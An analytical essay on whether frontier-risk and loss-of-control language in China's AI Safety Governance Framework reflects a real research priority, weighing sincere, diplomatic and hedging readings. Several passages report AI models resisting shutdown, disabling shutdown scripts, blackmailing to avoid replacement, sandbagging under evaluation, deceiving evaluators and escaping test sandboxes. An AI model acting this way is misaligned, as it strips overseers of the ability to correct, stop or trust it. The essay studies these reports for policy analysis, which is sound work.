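# Does the frontier-risk language in Chinese AI frameworks reflect a real research priority?

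## The documents, the bodies behind them and the words they use

Every September since 2024, a standards committee guided by China's internet regulator has published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which sorts the risks of AI and recommends ways to contain them. One of those risks is that advanced AI might escape human control. Over the same years, the Chinese government has pressed companies and officials to develop AI quickly and use it throughout the economy.

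The newest version from the committee (TC260), *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), states the two aims on adjoining pages. It calls AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and says AI must remain under human control at all times. Both aims also appear in other official statements. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on "AI+". *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, describes these opinions in its preface as a systematic push to spread AI through the whole of society. Eleven months later Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

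A state can want to develop AI and also guard against its dangers, just as countries that build dams study how dams fail. But we cannot tell from the warnings alone whether China pays people to work on the danger, or how that effort compares with its other goals for AI.

### Who issues what, and with what force

How much a statement about AI risk matters depends on who issued it. The Central Committee of the Communist Party sets the broadest direction. Its July 2024 decision, from a meeting known as the Third Plenum, contains 300 reform measures due by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. Speeches by the Party leader play a similar role. They provide phrases that ministries and committees adopt, but don't specify how to put them into practice.

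*Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides a usable ranking of the state's own documents. It collects 337,056 central directives from 1949 to 2023 and records the legal force of each. Laws and decisions of the National People's Congress, the legislature, rank highest, followed by administrative regulations, which mostly come from the State Council, and then by the rules of single ministries. Central directives set priorities, and each lower level of government interprets them and fills in the detail. The State Council's plans and opinions, including the one on AI+, are part of this system and give ministries and provinces goals to work towards.

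Directives differ in force as well as rank. Yuen Yuen Ang, one of the team that built the corpus, argues that the leadership mixes clear and vague orders on purpose, so that it can grant discretion in one place and enforce discipline in another, whereas scholars long held that the top of the Chinese system speaks in slogans and leaves officials to guess the rest. Sun and colleagues therefore label each passage by its effect on the official who reads it: it may forbid, authorise, urge flexible action, demand a result, or leave the matter open. "The government encourages" counts as authorising, while a target that will count towards an official's performance review is a demand. Single verbs can also show how binding a directive is. Brookings' *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* highlights a central circular that uses "must" (*bixu*, *yao*) where policy documents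 more often use "should" (*ying*). A reader can likewise check whether a warning about runaway AI requires anyone to act.

Among the ministries and agencies, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) matters most here. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC has issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. In May 2026, it issued a policy with the economic planner and the industry ministry on AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

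TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, works under the CAC's guidance and produces technical standards and the guidance that accompanies them. *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a January 2026 draft from TC260's secretariat, describes the secretariat's "practice guides" as technical documents that offer guidance. Standards can also be binding. China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Reports from think tanks such as CAICT inform officials and companies but don't bind them.

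The Framework is one of the non-binding documents, but it has real, if indirect, influence on companies. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a presenter on state television asked how a document that is guidance rather than mandatory law would lead companies to act. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, answered that regulators can use it to assess companies, and that companies which follow it earn their customers' trust. Sheehan and Singer also treat the 2025 version as non-binding, and as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulations.

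The preview is credible because the CAC guides the drafting and the acknowledgements of the 2025 version include leading research labs and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei. The series is also worth watching for a tactical reason. After its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not hurry to issue new binding law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has instead kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

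The Framework cannot fund research. Version 3.0 covers principles, risk categories, countermeasures and advice for developers and users, and no chapter deals with funding. Research money in China moves through other channels, such as the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, and the New Generation AI National Science and Technology Major Project, a central programme for directed research. The lack of a budget in the Framework is no evidence of indifference, since a standards committee has no research money to hand out. But a warning in the Framework also commits its drafters to very little.

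### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, as in freedom from accidents, and security, as in protection from enemies, including political ones. English translators render it differently. TC260 used "Safety" in the English title of its 2024 framework, while China Daily (2024) called the same document a framework on AI "security". ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) shows that a set of company commitments from July 2025 has *anquan* once in its Chinese title and "Security and Safety" in its English one. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, uses both words, separated by a slash, in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

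For years Party leaders have repeated that China must ensure AI is "*anquan*, reliable and controllable", which can be read in two ways. It could be about content control, meaning that models produce nothing the Party would censor and the technology stays in the state's hands. It could also be about preventing catastrophe, in which case a powerful system must do what its makers intend and stop when they tell it to. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, judged from context that the leaders had national security and sovereign control in mind. The CAC's early rules fit that judgement, since they required "*anquan* evaluations" of algorithms to keep politically sensitive or otherwise harmful content from spreading.

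Yet the phrase does not always have that meaning. The official English text of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) uses "safety" here. In September 2026, reporters asked a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about American researchers who fear that AI could kill everyone. He spoke of safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" and then returned to the old formula, "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). In that exchange, the formula could at least be understood as referring to catastrophic risk.

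Two days earlier, on 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an article on AI *anquan* with a very different emphasis. He listed six risks, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. The first was the threat to political and ideological security from deepfakes and hostile propaganda, followed by cyberattacks, leaked secrets, foreign technological monopoly, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. The list did not include AI escaping its operators' control. The Framework itself also uses the word broadly. Version 3.0 counts foreign export controls that cut off chips and software among the *anquan* risks inherent in AI, an entry that OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* singles out as the most remarkable in the document. A budget line for "AI *anquan*" could therefore fund work on runaway systems, political filters or a domestic supply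 of chips, and a reader would need the task description to know which.

### Frontier risk and loss of control

*Frontier risk* means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems, for instance through help with biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, or loss of control. Chinese regulators also deal with AI risks outside this definition, such as biased algorithms and leaked personal data.

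*Loss of control* (失控, *shikong*) means a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A report summarised in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* distinguishes three degrees of it: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Chinese usage is looser than any of these. In version 3.0, TC260 uses *shikong* both for a single robot that goes wrong within a group of machines and for AI agents whose behaviour escapes their users' control. The English text of version 2.0 also refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the concern is that terrorists might gain that knowledge. The word *shikong* alone, like *anquan*, is therefore weak evidence.

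### How the concern reached official texts

Scientists raised the issue first. Around 2020 Andrew Yao began to discuss AI safety in public talks. Yao holds the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Sheehan describes him as perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory and a dean at Peking University, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. Gao and his co-authors wrote that such a system might improve itself repeatedly until it far exceeded human abilities, and that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The argument was familiar abroad, but it was notable coming from Gao, who sat on high-level advisory bodies and had briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, on AI.

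In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry issued six non-binding ethical norms for AI, one of which was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Almost the same words appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi introduced in October 2023, so in this case the wording passed from advisers up to the head of the Party.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had made the subject respectable. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence devoted a full day of its conference to frontier safety. In October Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University also founded the International Dialogues on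 AI Safety with Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and the first meeting was held that month. Four more had followed by April 2026, in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

These scientists did not all agree on the urgency. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Yao and Zhou Bowen, the new head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, both called for research effort to shift quickly towards safety. Gao, whose paper had given the early warning, described general intelligence as a distant possibility.

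In November 2023 a Chinese vice minister of science attended the AI Safety Summit in Britain, where China, the United States, the European Union and others signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Eight months later, in July 2024, the Third Plenum's resolution included a single clause on the subject. The official English version calls on China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's resolution on reforms* (2024) instead refers to an "AI security supervision system", since *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

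Sheehan inferred the clause's meaning from its position. It is in the decision's section on national security, under public security. It follows disaster relief, food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards, and comes directly after a call for stronger cybersecurity. AI-generated content is covered in a separate section. He concluded that the Party was thinking of large-scale threats to the public rather than censorship. The inference is a good one, but it rests on the order of a list, and the texts that followed differed in emphasis. An official explainer listed jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" and the controllability of large general-purpose models. When the Politburo held a study session on public safety on 28 February 2025, AI risk again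 appeared alongside disasters, food and drugs, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a research and advisory group in Beijing and Singapore. The 2024 placement was therefore probably deliberate, but it does not show which dangers the leaders meant.

TC260 then released version 1.0 of the Framework on 9 September 2024, the date given in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Version 2.0 appeared on 15 September 2025, according to Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the yearly cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

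### What counts as a research priority

From here on, frontier risk counts as a research priority if the state sets money aside for it, assigns people to it and expects definite results, all to a degree comparable with its other AI goals. The comparison is the hardest condition to meet, because a government that funds AI on China's scale will probably fund a little of almost everything, and a few grants on runaway systems would show only that researchers had applied for them. People matter separately from money because an institute can be launched before it has any researchers of its own. Results matter because a call for proposals that specifies a working test for deceptive models commits the funder to more than a call for reflection on AI and society does.

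Binding rules are separate from research funding. A regulator can require developers to test their agents without funding any studies, and regulators may never use research that a funder has supported for years.

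## Three readings of the language and what each predicts

Analysts disagree about why Chinese documents warn that AI could escape human control. Some think the people behind the warnings are worried and want the problem researched (the sincere reading). Others think the warnings mainly serve China's standing in international AI governance (the diplomatic reading). Still others think the warnings keep a risk Beijing considers distant on the policy agenda, so that research and rules can expand if it comes closer (the hedging reading). Each reading predicts different budgets, institutes and rules.

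### Sincere concern

In 2024 Sheehan saw "mounting evidence" that China shared Western scientists' worries about extreme risks from AI, citing a growing number of research papers, public statements and government documents. He explained that such worries could reach the government because senior Chinese academics sit on official advisory bodies and often have a stronger voice in policy than American academics do, while Chinese business leaders are less inclined and less able to shape the debate. So once Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and other well-placed scientists were alarmed, they could take their concerns to the government. The phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" fits this account, since it went from an expert committee to Xi in two years.

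Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI made a similar case in a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. Ng said the Chinese government's actions on AI were motivated by social stability, which includes content control, by economic growth, and by "genuine concern about AI safety", which she tied to national security and the safety of the Chinese public. She thought people often overlooked this third motive. As evidence, she cited an April 2023 Politburo meeting, whose official summary called on China to value the development of artificial general intelligence and give priority to preventing its risks. She did not claim that concern about safety outweighed the other two motives.

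Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the advisory firm Trivium China, argues in the firm's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. A government can believe that AI is dangerous and still refuse an American proposal to slow down, so we can infer little about its beliefs from the refusal.

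Chinese scientists have said alarming things about AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American research group that warns of human extinction from AI, quotes Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab wrote that the Framework's aims include protecting humanity's long-term survival. But his commentary appeared on the website of the CAC, and we would expect the regulator to publish praise for the Framework whatever its motives were.

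### Diplomacy

The best-researched case for the diplomatic reading concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. It concludes that the government's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation", mainly because the network represents China in conversations abroad and showed little sign that it would test models at home. This lets China take part in the international debate without placing requirements on its own developers.

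Yet Singer and colleagues also found that the network's experts "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks, and they thought a speech by Xi suggested that those experts might be influencing the leadership. Their diplomatic reading therefore applies to the state's reasons for supporting the network, not to the experts' own motives.

China has an obvious motive for such diplomacy. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about being excluded from international governance, and The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026) describes a government that wants an equal seat where others set AI standards. Version 2.0 of the Framework also calls for work on global rules through the UN, the G20, BRICS and other bodies, as Geopolitechs points out.

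Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, goes further, calling version 3.0 "clearly aimed for Western audiences" because it also came out in English. That is thin evidence, since versions 1.0 and 2.0 had official English translations too. Sheehan and Singer took the translations into account and still judged version 2.0 to be mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They explained that the audience matters because a text for foreigners should be read first as diplomacy, while one for domestic readers is more likely to reflect what its drafters think.

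### Hedging

According to the hedging reading, officials consider loss of control possible but not urgent, and they name it now because doing so takes little effort and makes later action easier. No one seems to have argued for the whole reading, but several people have proposed parts of it.

The CAC requires Chinese developers to carry out security assessments and to enter certain AI systems in its registry. Tse told the Carnegie Council that if regulators came to worry that AI could help produce dangerous chemicals, they could easily add that risk to the registry and the assessments. Ng said that regulators were not yet using these tools against frontier risks.

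Other analysts give reasons to expect the effort to rise and fall. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles since 2017 as China's view of its own technological and economic position has changed. If the pattern holds, officials might pay more attention to frontier risk once they believe that Chinese models have caught up. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, similarly wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk American companies were debating. Thorbecke reports him saying that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". Xu doesn't speak for the state, but his remark shows how someone can accept that a risk exists and still put off spending on it.

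A serious accident could have the same effect as a rise in capability. Trivium China thinks only a major security incident could change how Beijing handles the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

The hedging reading is hard to test because it can fit almost any evidence. Its defenders can describe a small budget as preparation and a larger one as the next stage of preparation. To test it, we have to say in advance what should trigger a larger budget. The natural candidates are highly capable Chinese models and worrying behaviour by them, and both may already be here. Thorbecke reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in the isolated environment where testers were examining its cyber skills. If more such events occur and research on control stays small, the hedging reading becomes harder to believe.

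### The sceptics and political control

Some critics doubt that Chinese talk of AI safety is about safety at all. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) calls China's AI governance "an instrument of political control". He argues that Chinese diplomats leave terms such as "AI safety" undefined abroad, which hides the authoritarian meaning these terms have at home. He points to binding rules that require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and to refuse content that subverts state power. He also notes that version 2.0 of the Framework lists challenges to the social order and supply chain safety among its risks.

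Remler is right about the binding rules. Sheehan and Singer likewise call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's regulations to date. But the same version of the Framework also covers loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction, which Remler's description omits. His report largely leaves uncontrolled AI behaviour to other researchers because that danger may not be unique to Chinese systems. It does report that agents built on models from the developer DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is evidence of weak safeguards at one company, but it has little bearing on what research the state funds.

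Remler's main premise, that the Party tolerates no independent centre of power, could even support the sincere reading, because such a party has good reason to fear a machine that nobody controls. Sheehan and Singer write of the risk that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". But a strong state may trust its own powers too much to worry. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. Officials who think this would work would see little need for research into why a capable system might resist being switched off.

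### Different people, different motives

All three readings can be true at once, because "China" here includes scientists, regulators, diplomats and Party leaders. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) sorts these groups roughly by what they want. The security ministry and the CAC want control over information and data, while the economic planner and the industry ministry want fast adoption of AI. A smaller community at Shanghai AI Lab and in universities works on frontier risk, but it has far less authority than either group. Lee admits that this division is untidy, since the CAC also supervises the committee that writes the Framework. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control over AI.

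The same division helps explain why two contributors to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) came away from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 with opposite impressions. They disagree less about the facts than about which part of the system matters. Alvin Graylin, relying on developers and on contacts close to the regulators, reported that leading developers treat safety as a matter of compliance and that regulators care mainly about content. He thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far, though he added that the subject was gaining attention in some safety institutions. Paul Triolo, who wrote mostly about Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua University and other research bodies, called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and saw a maturing network of institutions that foreigners should take seriously.

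Whether frontier risk is a real research priority depends mostly on whoever controls the money. The sincere reading is probably correct for Yao and Zeng, who have said similar things for years and to many audiences. It is much less certain for the ministries that set research budgets. Party leaders are the hardest to read, since outsiders mostly see only speeches and summaries that officials prepared for publication.

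### Borrowed wording

Another explanation for some of the language is that the drafters copied it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the text closely mirrors the commitments AI companies from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier. It adds that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy. A drafter who wants a document to look complete by international standards will include loss of control because foreign documents do, and may have no view on the danger.

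But copying doesn't prove a lack of interest. Doctors copy foreign treatment guidelines because they want their patients to recover. Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as an example of how AI safety ideas change as they spread from one political system to another. The Chinese call for lasting human control also predates the recent summits.

If the frontier-risk language were only copied, Chinese texts would appear soon after foreign ones and no research funding would follow. We can also look for anything the Chinese drafters added, such as a threshold, a deadline or a responsible agency. The company commitments do poorly on this test. A second version in July 2025 put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, which had signed the first, was not among the signatories.

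### What each reading predicts

The table lists what we should expect to find if each reading is correct. We inferred these predictions from the readings, and their proponents have not published them as forecasts.

| Evidence | Sincere | Diplomatic | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Repeated calls that name loss of control and ask for a technical result, with growing budgets | Money for conferences, exchanges and studies of global governance | Small exploratory grants that grow only after a trigger |
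| Staff | Full-time researchers and testers with work to do inside China | Well-known figures with foreign contacts and few staff of their own | A small group of specialists in existing institutes |
| Papers and tests | Tests of Chinese models for deception or resistance to shutdown, including embarrassing results | Reports for foreign readers, with few results on Chinese models | Surveys, test methods and monitoring of current models |
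| Rules | Required tests that can delay or stop a release | Principles and voluntary pledges | Risk categories and draft standards that regulators can tighten later |
| Timing | Statements and money follow technical findings | Statements cluster around summits and UN meetings | Activity rises with Chinese capabilities or after an accident |

The sincere and hedging columns are the hardest to tell apart because both include some real research. They differ in how much research they include and whether it grows without a trigger. A developer might care about frontier risk and still spend little on safety testing. Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that American limits on chip exports leave them with less computing power for such testing.

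### Why some acts tell more than words

A *costly signal* is an act that would be a heavy burden for someone who did not mean it. The standard example is a warranty on a used car. A dealer with good cars loses little by offering one, but a dealer with bad cars would have to pay for many repairs. A buyer can therefore learn more from a warranty than from the claim "this car is reliable," which any dealer can make.

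An action is stronger evidence of concern about frontier risk when a government without that concern would be less likely to take it. A large international conference on AI safety is expensive, but a government that only wanted prestige would still pay for one. Signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 required little of China. Sheehan observed that the declaration placed no new requirements on signatories and that China had plenty of other reasons to attend the summit. He thought it would mean more if the government gave new powers to institutions that work on frontier safety, and more still if it created a counterpart to the British and American institutes. AI Frontiers similarly argues that a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence that the leadership is concerned.

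The strongest signal that the concern is real would be a regulator holding back a popular Chinese model because it had failed a test for loss of control. This would hurt the rapid adoption that the leadership wants, so a government with no interest in the risk would be very unlikely to do it. A research grant is a weaker signal because China can easily afford one. It is stronger evidence if the sums are large, the programme continues for years, or few foreigners are likely to hear of it, since a grant that nobody abroad notices brings no diplomatic credit. The research that best counts against the diplomatic reading may therefore also be the hardest for outsiders to find.

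Expertise can also signal that a priority is real. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that American officials can't simply believe Chinese counterparts who say they take a risk "very seriously", but that a long conversation often reveals whether they have thought seriously about it. Officials can't easily discuss how a test for deceptive behaviour goes wrong, for example, unless someone on their staff has run one. Sheehan warns that such knowledge doesn't guarantee action.

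### How far one piece of evidence should move us

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form, we take the odds between the readings before we look at the evidence and multiply them by how probable the evidence would be under each reading:

new odds = old odds × relative probability of the evidence

Suppose the sincere, diplomatic and hedging readings start out equally likely, and we search for a published funding call for research on loss of control. Say the chance of finding one is 0.6 if the sincere reading is right, 0.15 if the diplomatic one is and 0.3 if the hedging one is. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

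If we find a call, the new odds are 0.6 : 0.15 : 0.3, or 4 : 1 : 2, which gives the readings probabilities of about 57, 14 and 29 per cent. The sincere reading has gained a lot, but it is only twice as likely as the hedging reading. If we find no call, we use the chances of finding none under each reading (0.4, 0.85 and 0.7), and the probabilities become about 21, 44 and 36 per cent (they add up to 101 because of rounding).

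This assumes that we could have seen any call that existed, but some Chinese programmes do not publish all their calls. Suppose that half of the calls on loss of control stay unpublished, whichever reading is right. The chances of finding one then fall to 0.3, 0.075 and 0.15. Finding a call would count for as much as before, because the odds are still 4 : 1 : 2. If we find none, the probabilities are now about 28, 37 and 34 per cent, not far from where we started. An empty search would mean even less if officials were especially likely to keep this kind of research secret.

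The calculation assumes that exactly one reading is true, so it makes most sense for one actor at a time, such as the ministry that issued the call. We can also count a second piece of evidence at full strength only if it is independent of the first, so two articles that repeat the same finding should hardly move us more than one.

### A heavy reliance on Concordia AI

Much of the English-language evidence comes from Concordia AI, which makes it hard to find independent evidence. Its report *State of AI Safety in China*, first published in October 2023 at more than 150 pages, was the first attempt Tse knew of to map the whole field for foreign readers. Even critics use the group's work. The chart of cyber capabilities in Remler's report, for example, draws partly on Concordia AI's tests.

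Concordia AI also takes part in Chinese safety work, so it has reasons to find that work lively and serious. According to AI Frontiers, it worked with Shanghai AI Lab on a framework for managing frontier risks and on the model tests that accompanied it. Tse told the Carnegie Council that his group wanted to encourage international cooperation by closing a gap in information. The group had argued publicly for including China in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which Tse then attended. It had also consulted experts and supporters in China to make sure that the report matched their understanding.

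That is no reason to ignore Concordia AI. Ng volunteered findings that did not help her case, including that Chinese companies had been more passive than Western ones in governing frontier risks themselves. Concordia AI is a good guide to which papers and policies exist, since readers of Chinese can check the originals, but its view of how much they matter deserves more caution.

The Carnegie Endowment is a milder case of the same problem. Sheehan and Singer jointly direct its work on Chinese AI, and between them they have written leading statements of both the sincere and the diplomatic reading. MIRI cites the paper by Singer and colleagues, so a point that appears in both does not have two independent sources.

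## What the frameworks say about loss of control and how they rank it

The Framework sorts AI risks by source but does not rank them by importance. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and called the Party's order of priority among them a key question. We therefore have to infer the priority of loss of control from where the drafters place it, how sure they sound about it, which remedies they attach to it, and whether they call for research on it.

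### From the end of the list to the front

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks. It separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use, and divides the risks in use into dangers to cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking and ethics. The ethical dangers start with discrimination, followed by upheaval in the traditional social order and then "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". Such a system might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

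Version 1.0 already used the term "loss of control" loosely. An entry on fields such as self-driving and medical diagnosis lists it with degraded performance and interruptions among the faults that misuse or an outside attack can cause. In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no definition of loss of control for AI in Chinese writing. The centre distinguished between a machine failing to follow its rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to manage the machine.

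Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, described version 1.0 as giving frontier risks "substantial treatment". That is fair for weapons, but the framework gave only one sentence to the risk of an AI seizing control. On weapons, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it told developers to keep sensitive data from those fields out of training.

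Version 2.0 gave loss of control more prominence. The law scholar Wen Yuheng told the state broadcaster CCTV News that this version paid more attention to derivative risks, the knock-on effects of AI on matters such as jobs and ethics. The text of version 1.0 has only two risk categories, though Geopolitechs describes it as already having this third one. TC260 also added a principle in 2025, "trusted application and preventing loss of control", which The Straits Times highlights. Sheehan and Singer point out that a new appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first.

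In version 3.0, TC260 addresses loss of control in two places. The distant danger, that AI "may even" escape human control, stays among the derivative risks. The opening group now includes a nearer danger under model risks, where TC260 warns that a model pursuing a goal may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. Acquiring outside resources was part of a future scenario in 2024, but in 2026 it is on a list of model defects that starts with made-up answers.

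The fifth principle similarly calls for stronger action against "prominent risks" (突出风险), such as out-of-control behaviour by AI agents. This is about as close as the Framework comes to ranking loss of control, and it applies to agents, which companies are already selling. Wen also pointed to agents when explaining the new edition. He said that since late 2025 models had gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that what agents do online can now affect the physical world.

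Page counts are a crude measure of attention, but they fit this pattern. In the Chinese text of version 3.0, risks in the use of AI take up about six pages and derivative risks about two. Technical remedies for derivative risks get roughly one page, while a separate appendix on managing the risks of agents gets nine. That appendix may well help prevent loss of control, but much of what can go wrong with an agent is familiar from ordinary computer security, such as the stolen credentials, excessive permissions and poisoned tools that TC260 lists.

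### How sure the drafters sound

The English text of version 1.0 says "there is a risk" that AI will try to seize control. The Straits Times describes the warning in weaker terms, saying that this "could not be ruled out". According to the same newspaper, version 2.0 added that it might happen through a sudden "leap" in intelligence. Such a leap is still hypothetical, but officials might get little warning of one, which gives them a reason to prepare early.

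In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI "has already shown" a self-accelerating trend in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Gao Wen and his co-authors warned of such self-improvement in 2021. TC260 leaves open whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can foresee and control, and says only that the question needs "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕).

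They sound more certain about the behaviour of current models. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, they describe models that refused to stop when told to and changed or disabled their shutdown script. Other models noticed that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to raise their scores. They attribute all this to industry reports about "individual models" and name neither the models nor the developers.

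Some of this evidence probably came from abroad. The first case closely resembles experiments by Palisade Research, an American group, which CAICT had cited in January 2026. In those experiments, OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests. CAICT also reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid being shut down in 84 per cent of runs of one test scenario. The box in version 3.0 therefore fits the explanation that Chinese drafters get the frontier risks they list from foreign sources. It also shows that they keep up with test results and don't merely repeat the language of summit declarations.

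The framework now also covers graver harms. In version 1.0, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The matching sentence in version 3.0 adds risks to the "survival and development" of humanity. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun had already tied version 2.0's new principle on preventing loss of control to human survival. Sheehan and Singer cite another commentary, in which Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations.

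These commentaries show how informed Chinese readers understood version 2.0. However, Wang works at a laboratory that studies frontier risks, so we would expect him to emphasise them. Sheehan and Singer call such explainers an imperfect guide to future regulation.

Officials use calmer language when they announce the Framework themselves. The release notice for version 3.0, which Xinhua carried, names the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafting bodies and refers to updated risk categories and better remedies. It says that AI should be "safe and controllable" but doesn't mention loss of control. The CAC's announcement of version 2.0, which Geopolitechs translated, doesn't mention it either. Both notices are short, but a regulator that considered loss of control the most important change would probably have mentioned it.

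The same gap between experts and officials appeared at the World Internet Conference in November 2025, which the CAC organises. An expert committee presented a report there, led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, that warned of risks to human survival and proposed international procedures for halting dangerous experiments. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. AI Safety in China concluded that experts, rather than political leaders, were still driving the discussion of frontier risk there.

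### Remedies and research

Version 1.0 has no remedy aimed specifically at an AI that tries to seize control. Under ethical risks, TC260 asked developers to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination. It also called for systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas to have efficient emergency controls, and proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, for which it gave no figure. Both the controls and the registration might help contain a runaway system, but TC260 did not connect either to loss of control.

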